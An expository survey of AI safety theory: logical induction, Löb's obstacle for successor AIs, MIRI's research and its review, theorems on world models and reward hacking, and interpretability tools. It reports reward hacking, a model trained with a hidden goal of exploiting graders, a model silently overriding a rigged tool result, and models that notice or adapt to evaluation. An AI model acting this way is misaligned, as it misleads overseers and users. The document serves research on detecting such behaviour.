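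In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues found a way to assign such probabilities by treating them as prices. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays $1 if it is true, and its probability on day n is its price that day. A slow theorem prover publishes results, and by day n it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Traders are computer programs that look at the prices and place orders, and their running time on day n must grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

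If the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader can buy one share a day. If the prover publishes the theorem on day t, the trader has risked at most t/2 dollars by then, and it makes 50 cents a day forever after. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The trader's holdings on a given day have a possible value for each assignment of "true" and "false" that is logically compatible with what the prover has published so far. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind can exploit it.

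Traders can profit without knowing which statements are true. If φ and "not φ" together cost 90 cents, a trader can buy both and make 10 cents, whatever φ means. Each trader can therefore correct one kind of inconsistency, and the prices combine all their corrections.

The difficulty in constructing such a market is that the prices have to anticipate orders that depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues solved this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change, with no sudden switch from buying to selling. For a single trader, consider the rule

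new price = old price + shares ordered,

cut off at 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous rule of this kind must leave some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader either orders nothing, or buys at $1, or sells at $0, so it can't make a profit whatever turns out to be true. For example, a trader who orders 0.6 − p shares at price p leaves the price unchanged only at 60 cents, where it orders nothing.

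To handle all traders at once, the algorithm merges them into one firm. It lists every permitted trader and lets number k join on day k. For each whole number b, the firm includes a copy of trader k that can lose at most b dollars, and it multiplies that copy's orders by 2^(−k−b). The firm can therefore lose at most the sum of b·2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too. The firm would then exploit the market as well, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited. But each day the algorithm sets prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. It can only approximate these prices, but it keeps the errors so small that they never add up to more than a dollar, so no trader can exploit the market.

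Many other properties follow from the criterion. The price of every statement converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high. In the limit, the prices form a consistent set of probabilities, with 1 for every theorem. Prices can also become accurate before the prover reaches the statements. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and let φₙ be the statement that it does so on input n. Checking φₙ by running the program may take far longer than n days, but the price of φₙ on day n still approaches $1 as n grows, because otherwise a trader who had noticed the pattern could get rich.

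All of this happens eventually, but Garrabrant and colleagues proved that there is no general method for computing when. Suppose we could compute, for any statement φ and any margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then test whether φ is a theorem by searching in parallel for a proof of φ and, for ever smaller margins, for a day past the deadline on which the price is still too low. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the second succeeds, because the criterion rules out certainty about a statement that does not follow from the axioms, so the price settles somewhere below $1. This would give us a method for deciding what is provable in arithmetic, which logicians have known since 1936 to be impossible.

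This applies to every logical inductor, however well it is programmed. The algorithm in the paper is also extremely slow because it works through all possible traders by brute force. Its inventors called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They suggested trying a simpler version with simple traders in a narrow field, but left the experiment for later.

The lack of a deadline matters for safety because an AI that reasoned this way could be badly wrong about a particular danger when that danger arose, even though every theorem in the paper was true. Its operators also cannot tell it to concentrate on one question. And there is no guarantee that it will reason sensibly about the consequences of an action it is certain not to take, which the theory of choice required.

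### Trusting a successor

An AI that designs a smarter AI can't work out in advance everything its successor will do, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. It has to rely on the successor's way of reasoning, and the programme found that a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 was an obstacle to doing so.

Suppose that the parent and its successor each act only after proving that the action is safe, and that both use the same formal system T, such as ordinary arithmetic. Let φ be the statement that a certain action is safe. The parent knows that if the successor takes the action, then T proves φ. To conclude that the action is safe, the parent must also prove that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who trusts T would accept this, but by Löb's theorem, T can prove it only if T can already prove φ.

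We can derive this from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove φ, which is equivalent to the enlarged system being consistent. It therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" makes T inconsistent, T proves φ.

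The parent therefore can't approve its successor's proofs in general. It has to establish the safety of each action separately, which is the work it was supposed to hand over. Adding the missing step to the same system for every statement φ would let the system prove everything, including falsehoods.

One way around this is for the successor to use a weaker system. Let T₀ be arithmetic, let T₁ be arithmetic plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. A parent that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄. But the fifth successor has only T₀ and can't trust a successor of its own, which is a problem for a machine that is supposed to keep improving. Researchers at MIRI found a refinement in which no generation specifies its level, so the levels don't have to run out. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar put a version of it into a theorem-proving program in 2015, but they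 had to assume strong extra axioms about infinite sets.

Another approach uses probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's present probability for φ, conditional on its giving φ a probability above 95 per cent on some later day, will in the limit be at least about 95 per cent. So it trusts its later self, which is roughly what Löb's theorem rules out for a system that relies on proof. It avoids the paradox because this trust is slightly imprecise. Consider the sentence "my price on day n will be below 80 cents". For large n, the market price of this sentence is so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell whether it is above or below. A rule that distinguished exactly between 79.999 and 80 cents would bring the paradox back.

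This theorem is a real advance, but it solves only part of the original problem. The later self it describes is the same algorithm with more time to compute, whereas a self-improving AI might build a successor of a different design. The theorem also covers only beliefs, not how the successor will act on them. Like the other guarantees of logical induction, it gives no bound on how long it takes to hold.

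### The review of 2016

By 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, was considering a grant to MIRI and found the work unusually hard to judge. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results by newer staff, so the selection was not quite MIRI's strongest. Four of the results were about uncertainty in mathematics, including an early form of logical induction, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper.

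The four technical advisers were Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student acted as outside reviewers. Logical induction was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme as a whole.

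The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

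Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It said it might be wrong about the research, and it wanted to recognise MIRI's early work explaining the problem of giving AI the right goals.

The verdict on quality is weaker evidence than it looks. MIRI had predicted that reviewers with so little time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, their reaction was not much evidence either way. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic. A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine learning researcher had judged logical induction very favourably.

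The judgement about deep learning has held up much better. Ten of the 20 years have passed, and the most capable systems are large trained networks.

### Dewey's estimate and Soares's reply

In 2017 Dewey quantified these doubts. He estimated that if the core of the programme matured while people did little other research on AI safety, there was about a 20 per cent chance that it would significantly help researchers build safe systems by the time anyone could build advanced AI. Taking other research into account lowered his estimate to about 10 per cent.

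Dewey's main doubt was whether the theory would apply, and he put the chance that it would at roughly 25 per cent. He knew of no one who had used a complete description of ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, and two accomplished researchers had told him it inspired them, but MIRI was hoping for much more than that. A practical version of the theory might also need too much computation to run, or its approximations might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Even if someone could describe a neural network as an approximation to some ideal, the description might not help anyone see how the network would fail.

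He also noticed that few AI researchers had taken up the work, though several had taken up other problems that MIRI had raised. He didn't think MIRI's unusual style and its distance from universities fully explained this. But he knew that good work could be neglected, because few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he believed was good philosophy.

The figure fell from 20 to 10 per cent because he had hopes for a rival approach, training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. This approach fitted existing methods, and he expected that if it left important gaps, some would show up as failures in weaker systems. Even so, he thought 10 per cent was enough to justify supporting some of the work, because hardly anyone else would pay for it.

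Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied that AIXI was a poor test because it combined ideas the field already used, and so had little to add. He preferred to compare the work with that of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. People who design learning systems often use Bayes's theorem to understand why a method works, even when the system never calculates with it. Soares thought a good theory of logical uncertainty could be useful in the same way.

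He also denied that MIRI wanted to prove every line of an AI's code safe. He expected most serious flaws to be obvious, because the system either wouldn't work or would clearly be pursuing the wrong goals. He worried that its developers would then be unable to fix it in any reasonable time. He compared this with an early decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which seemed minor in the 1970s but was still causing security holes decades later.

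Soares answered the complaint about AIXI well, but he did not resolve Dewey's main doubt. Bayes's theorem helps engineers who choose a method and want to know why it works. In a large trained network, much of the reasoning comes from weights that nobody chose, so engineers can't apply a theory of good reasoning to it until somebody finds out what those weights do. No example of the kind Dewey was looking for seems to have appeared since.

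### What became of the programme

MIRI had already started to hedge by May 2016, when it announced a second agenda, on the safety of systems descended from existing machine learning. In 2017 it began another line of research, mostly kept private, into building AI that people could understand. Late in 2020 its leaders said that this work had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because it no longer expected research on safe design to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left later that year.

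Others have continued this work, including Vanessa Kosoy, whose paper was one of the five results in the 2016 review and got very mixed reviews. Her "learning-theoretic agenda" keeps MIRI's aim of a mathematical account of agents but seeks results like those in learning theory, with explicit limits on how much an agent loses while it learns and on its computing time.

The newest theorem is in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026). In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and has to discover their results. The usual guarantees assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment completely, which is unrealistic if the environment contains people or other AIs as complicated as the learner. In a robust bandit, a hypothesis describes only some features of the environment, and an adversary may decide the rest.

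In each of T rounds, the learner picks a point x in a ball and sees an outcome y in another ball. Its reward is a·x + b·y, where a and b are known. There is also a hidden rule, Cy + Bx + d = 0. The adversary chooses the probabilities of the outcomes, but the average outcome has to obey the rule. Let V be the highest expected reward per round that a player who knew the rule could be sure of, whatever the adversary did. The learner's regret is

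R = T·V − (its expected total reward).

Kosoy and Pathak proved that there is a learner whose computing time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem. Whatever the hidden rule, the learner's regret is at most √T times a factor that is logarithmic in T and polynomial in the dimensions, the range of the reward and 1/S. S measures how far the rule is from an awkward case in which its solutions only just touch the ball of outcomes. In the worst case, no learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

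Apart from those factors, the average loss per round over T rounds is at most proportional to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts this bound to a tenth. Logical induction has no comparable bound. But the result is fragile, because the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes come from a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in higher dimensions) instead of a ball, so there is almost certainly no fast method for every case.

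The theorem is still very limited as a safety guarantee. It covers a learner that people design for the purpose, with a reward they can write down. Each round also starts fresh, so the learner can recover from bad mistakes it makes while learning the rule, whereas some mistakes by a powerful AI would be permanent. Kosoy and Pathak call the work "a small step". A more general paper by Alexander Appel and Kosoy (2025) covers some problems in which actions have lasting effects, but it doesn't show that a computer could do the learning quickly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies related ideas to agents that learn from reward.

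The two authors proved most of a weaker bound, about T^(2/3), themselves. They gave their notes to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √T. ARIA and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded the authors.

Kosoy has also considered how such theorems might apply to systems that people actually use. Ideally, a practical algorithm would have its own proof of safety. Failing that, researchers could prove an impractical algorithm safe and argue that a practical one is similar enough. Her example is Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation and, under suitable conditions, provably learns the best choices. The theory helped people invent deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network and works on much larger problems but has no such proof.

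### Did the theory fail?

The industry went another way, but agent foundations was also incomplete. If companies had given up large neural networks in 2016, MIRI would have had no design to offer them. Logical induction filled part of one gap, and only in the limit. Researchers had partial solutions to the problem of trust in a successor, but still had no satisfactory account of choice or of an agent that is part of its own world.

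Deep learning has not refuted the theory either. Soares never claimed that people needed to understand good reasoning to build powerful AI. He said he would have been less worried if they did, because then anyone able to build it would also have the knowledge to make it safe. Companies have now built very capable systems without the theory, as he feared. This is evidence against the hope that designers would choose to work from a theory of reasoning, but not evidence that such a theory can't be found.

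The attempt was also small. At the time of the review, MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and had been doing full-time technical research for only three years. If developing a theory of reasoning takes many steps that must be done in order, three years was too short to show that no such theory exists. The attempt does show that the work was slow, which is a serious fault in a plan that had to be finished before somebody else built powerful AI.

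It is still unclear whether good reasoning has a simple core. If trained networks turn out to reason with many special tricks, Christiano's suspicion that reasoning is messy will look right, and an exact theory of ideal agents will probably never explain much about them. If researchers instead find compact, general methods inside the networks, some of the old mathematics could still apply to systems whose builders never used it.

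## Theorems that hold however the system was built

Theorems whose premises concern only what a system does can apply even when its internal workings are opaque. They cover a neural network, a hand-written program or a design that nobody has invented yet, as long as the system behaves as the premises require. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for determining how arbitrary programs behave, but these theorems don't need one. They derive one fact about a system's behaviour from another, and the hard part is finding out whether the first fact is true.

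Wentworth called results of this kind "selection theorems" in 2021, but the idea is older. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They defined "model" so loosely that a controller that does the same thing in every situation could qualify, and a much better version of the theorem did not appear until 2025.

### What competence implies

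*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at multi-step tasks must have learned how its surroundings work. The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, where taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). It also assumes that the agent sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A complete list of these probabilities is a world model, because anyone who has it can simulate the world.

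The agent receives goals made of sub-goals that it must achieve in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. A goal may also offer a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The premise is that for every goal of depth n or less,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds),

where δ is the agent's failure rate. Nothing here refers to weights or training.

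The researchers extract the model by making the agent bet on outcomes. For example, to learn how often a stiff door opens when a robot pushes it, they give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. In both, it presses a button and then pushes the door 50 times. If it presses the red button, the door must open at most k times. If it presses the blue button, the door must open more than k times. The robot can't change how likely the door is to open, so its best option is to choose the likelier outcome, and the button it presses reveals its choice. The researchers raise k from zero until the robot switches from blue to red.

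If the door really opens 30 per cent of the time, the chance of at most 14 openings is 45 per cent and the chance of at most 15 is 57 per cent, so a perfect agent switches at k = 15. The estimate is (15 − ½)/50, or 0.29. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3 has some leeway, but it still has to switch at 14, 15 or 16, because any other choice would make it fail too often. Repeating the bet for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in each probability P is at most

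√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A bet on 50 pushes has depth 101, with one sub-goal for the button and two for each push. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an outcome that happens half the time. For an outcome that happens 1 per cent of the time, the error is at most 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the extracted model may leave that outcome out. Guaranteeing an estimate within a tenth of the true 1 per cent would, under this bound, require competence at goals of depth 22,000. For a one-in-a-million outcome, a depth of about 2.2 million only reduces the error to the size of the probability. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where rare outcomes are often the ones that matter.

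The goals must also have more than one step. An agent that is perfect at one-step goals may reveal nothing about the probabilities, since it only has to know which action is best.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the premise was false and the bound gave no guarantee. The procedure still worked. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. But these agents planned with explicit, built-in world models. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model, which is less interesting than finding one in a network not designed to have one.

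*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) helps explain why the extraction worked even though a premise was false. Nayebi proved a similar bound that depends on the agent's average failure over the bets rather than its worst, and that also covers agents that choose partly at random. But if dangerous situations make up one bet in a thousand, an agent can be wrong about all of them and still have an average failure of only 0.001. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent draws a distinction its goals never test.

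Real agents rarely see the whole state of the world, and when they don't, a simple bet shows only whether an event is more likely than not. Nayebi recovers the probability by comparing the event with lotteries that have different chances of winning. With ten lotteries and an average failure of 1 per cent, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.15. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), funded by ARIA, keeps the worst-case premise and covers the same two complications. The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin on every bet would still do at least half as well as the best one. In the earlier example, the error bound for a fifty-fifty outcome rises from 0.075 to 0.12. Cifuentes acknowledges that the goals refer to states the agent can't see, so the agent may achieve a goal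 without being able to tell.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

When people train an AI by reward, the reward they choose is nearly always a proxy for what they want. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when such a proxy is safe to optimise, without assuming anything about how training proceeds.

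A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Let J₁(π) be the total proxy reward that policy π can expect, and J₂(π) the total true reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Going from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse.

In a version of their cleaning-robot example, the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic and bedroom.

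| What the robot does | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Cleans nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cleans the bedroom and kitchen with probability 0.9, otherwise nothing | 1.8 | 0.9 |

If the robot can only clean the attic, clean the other two rooms or do nothing, the proxy is safe. It gives the attic the same score as the other two rooms together, but it never ranks a worse option above a better one. Once the robot may also act at random, the proxy scores cleaning the attic at 1 and another policy at 0.9, even though that policy is worth nearly twice as much.

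The theorem shows that this nearly always happens. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, meaning a region in which one can nudge every action probability a little in any direction without leaving it. Then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Each such sum has a direction in which it rises fastest, and unless the two directions coincide, some small change to the policy raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies close to the best does not help, because those policies contain an open set too.

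If a system can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is almost always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this result, which missed a degenerate exception. Engineers could therefore use a proxy more safely by limiting the system to a short list of behaviours, but they would give up most of what makes a general system useful.

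The theorem is limited in two ways. First, it shows that there is a pair of policies that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite orders, but training may never find that pair. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and earn a low proxy reward, but this disagreement between the rewards is no practical concern. Second, the theorem doesn't strictly cover large networks. A language model can receive vastly more different inputs than it has weights, so the policies it can represent form a lower-dimensional set within the space of all policies. That set doesn't contain an open set, which the theorem requires. Skalse and colleagues found that some infinite sets of this kind allow a safe simplification of the true reward and others do not.

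Later work mostly looks for a definition closer to what happens in training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the original definition "clearly too restrictive". Its replacement starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts optimising the proxy as hacking only if it leaves people worse off than the reference policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of repairing a proxy rules this out. This is a positive guarantee, but its value depends on how good the reference policy is.

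*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad family of methods, as a proxy is optimized harder, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Someone who could measure the true reward would know when to stop, but people use proxies because they usually can't measure it.

Skalse and colleagues' original definition of hacking is still useful where an automatic checker grades a model's answers and sometimes accepts wrong ones, a setting that *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies. Suppose 40 per cent of answers are correct and accepted, and 10 per cent are wrong and accepted. If training changes these figures to 60 and 30 per cent, the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from a fifth to a third, but this is not hacking under the definition because the model is correct more often. If training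 changes them to 35 and 45 per cent, it is hacking, because the checker accepts more answers while the model gets fewer right.

### From an extracted model to a safe plan

Suppose people do extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to decide which plans are safe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the reward-hacking theorem to this case. On any set of policies that contains an open set, a wrong model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, apart from the same trivial exceptions.

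Small reversals may not matter. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and ignore a reversal unless the model and the real world each favour their own choice by more than ε. Let d be the largest error in the model's predictions for any action, measured as the total probability it puts in the wrong place. Then no serious reversal is possible if the planner looks ahead at most

H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/d ) ]

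steps, and no longer horizon is safe for every task.

With ε = 1, an error of 0.01 allows 11 steps. An error of 0.075, which the extraction bound permitted for a fifty-fifty outcome, allows fewer than five. So even if an agent is nearly as good as possible at goals with 101 sub-goals, the theorems guarantee the extracted model's predictions only a few steps ahead. Planning 100 steps ahead would require an error of about 0.0001. Under the general bound, that requires competence at goals with about 50 million sub-goals, though a sharper approximation for small failure rates lowers the figure to a few hundred thousand. The experiment suggests that extraction is often much more accurate than these worst-case figures, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

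### Checking the premise

To confirm that the robot wins its bets as often as it should, a tester has to let it push the door many times. The tester can then count how often the door opens, so there is no need to extract the answer from the robot. People learn something new from the theorem only if the agent's performance on tested goals is a good guide to its performance on untested ones. This is an assumption about how a trained system generalises, which is hard to check when the system is opaque.

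The number of goals is another problem. The 20-state world already has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, each with its own series of bets, and nobody can list the states of a hospital or a power grid. A system might also behave differently when tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that passing a finite set of tests does not establish that a system that adapts to being evaluated is aligned with what people want.

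Skalse and colleagues' premises are easier to accept, since hardly anyone thinks a practical reward ranks every policy exactly as people would. But their theorem is a warning, and no one can use it to certify a particular system as safe.

### Knowledge and conduct

Even if the premise holds, we can infer from the world-model theorem only what an agent has learned, not what it will do. The theorem applies equally to an agent trained to hurt people and one trained to help them. Richens and colleagues add that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. They think it could help with safety by giving people a model of surroundings they couldn't have modelled themselves, which they could use to check the agent's plans.

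Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) came closer to a safety guarantee in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* by asking which actions one can rule out in a situation the agent has never faced. They assumed that the agent picks the action its internal model rates best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the situations people have observed.

One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the observed data, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure, and among them the first treatment always works while the second works half the time. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients whose blood pressure another drug has corrected. For the 40 per cent, choosing the first treatment over the second adds 0.2 to the overall success rate. For the other 60 per cent, nobody has seen how either treatment works once blood pressure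 is good, so in the AI's internal model the first treatment could add anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6. Its total advantage could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so observers can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, however long they have watched it.

The theorem gives an exact condition for ruling out an action, and the condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the data. This guarantee covers untested situations and applies to any design that satisfies the assumptions. But Bellot and colleagues also proved that if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any action. Data about the new setting can narrow the range of possible actions, though in their example it wasn't enough to predict which treatment the AI would choose when it moved from young patients to older ones.

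## How much is understood about trained networks

The observers in Bellot and colleagues' paper could only watch what an agent did. A network's developers also have its weights, and can record every number it calculates while producing an answer. If they could work out from those numbers how the network chooses its actions, they could rule out actions that no record of past behaviour rules out.

### What developers know and what they lack

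A developer has a network's architecture, weights, training rule and usually its training data, but lacks a description of the algorithm that the weights carry out and an account of how the network will treat inputs unlike those it was trained on. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Engineers also built steam engines before there was a theory of how they worked, but they knew what each valve was for.

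*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problems that gaps in understanding can cause. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

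Suppose a bank wants a guarantee that the model will always report what its tools return, or else mention that it disagrees. That specification is easy to write down, but to prove that the model meets it for every input, as the seL4 team did for their kernel, an engineer would have to know where in the calculation the network compares the tool's number with its own and how it chooses between them. Without knowing that algorithm, the engineer can only test examples. And without an account of how the network generalises, the bank can learn little from a thousand tests on sums about whether the model would also override an account balance.

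Knowing the training data and the training rule does not fill these gaps. Early versions of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or Arabic. The researchers eventually traced this to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. The company had those examples all along, yet nobody had predicted the effect. Similarly, a developer who retrains a network to remove one fault has no theorem to predict what else the retraining will change.

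### Finding features

As a network processes a fragment of text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Many neurons, the single units of the calculation, seemed to stand for more than one thing, though researchers had first hoped that each would stand for only one. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns.

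A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate those patterns. It takes an activation h, calculates a strength f for each of a very large number of candidate features, and rebuilds the activation from them:

f = max(0, Wh + b),  ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m·d_m

Each d is a fixed direction of length one. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

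The first term rewards rebuilding the activation accurately. The second penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with only a few features. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and name it, for example, "arithmetic". They can test the name by adding the feature's direction to the activation, a technique called steering, and watching how the output changes.

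In 2024 OpenAI measured how much an autoencoder with 16 million features left out when it reconstructed GPT-4's activations. When the reconstructed activations replaced the originals, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tried such features in an audit. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the automatic graders used in training. One supposed bias was to favor recipes containing chocolate. An AI auditor had to discover the goal behind the dozens of habits the model had learned. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They contained a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of exploiting a grader.

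The volume of output is another problem. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. In one conversation, a model had to name the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and it answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, but an autoencoder trained on the average activation over the whole reply had a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles. Averaging loses detail, though. A judge could pick the right passage out of ten 74 per cent of the time from the averaged features, compared with 95 per cent from ordinary features.

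Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thinks autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. He reports that simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change (Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). Autoencoders are also hard to base a guarantee on, because they produce a list of the features they found but not of the ones they missed.

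### Tracing circuits

A list of features still does not explain how the network gets from a question to an answer. To find out, researchers run the network on one prompt and estimate how strongly each active feature contributes to each later one. They discard the weak links and draw the rest as an "attribution graph". Then they suppress or strengthen particular features to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

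For the rigged tool, the graph contained an "ends in 91" feature that was active while the network was still processing the question, so the network had worked out the sum before it called the tool. Its answer drew on both that result and an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output, but its own result had the stronger effect. This helps an investigator because it points to a mundane cause for something that looks like deception. The bank would still not know in which other cases the network's own figure would override the tool's.

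Sometimes a traced mechanism accounts for most of a behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. They traced the fall to attention, the part of the network that controls how much one position in the text draws on another. Features that detect harm were interacting with a refusal feature to reduce the network's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent, so that feature accounts for about 45 of the 52 points lost.

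That result is impressive, but it covers only one narrow format in one small model. Coverage is generally much lower. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also describes only one prompt and omits anything the features don't capture.

### Translating activations into text

The newest of these methods has a language model describe an activation in words instead of using features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their version a natural language autoencoder. They make two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, takes an activation and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

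Both copies first practise on summaries of text that another model has written, because without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense. Then the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and earns more reward the closer the reconstructor gets, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The score is

1 − (average squared error) ÷ (variance of the activations),

so 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Practice on summaries gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

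The descriptions are somewhat connected to what the network does. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet about a carrot, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the network's own activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house".

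Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the audit with the hidden motive, an auditor with this tool succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing any training data. Auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. The method also detected signs that Claude was treating a task as a test on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. This hardly ever appeared in the model's written reasoning.

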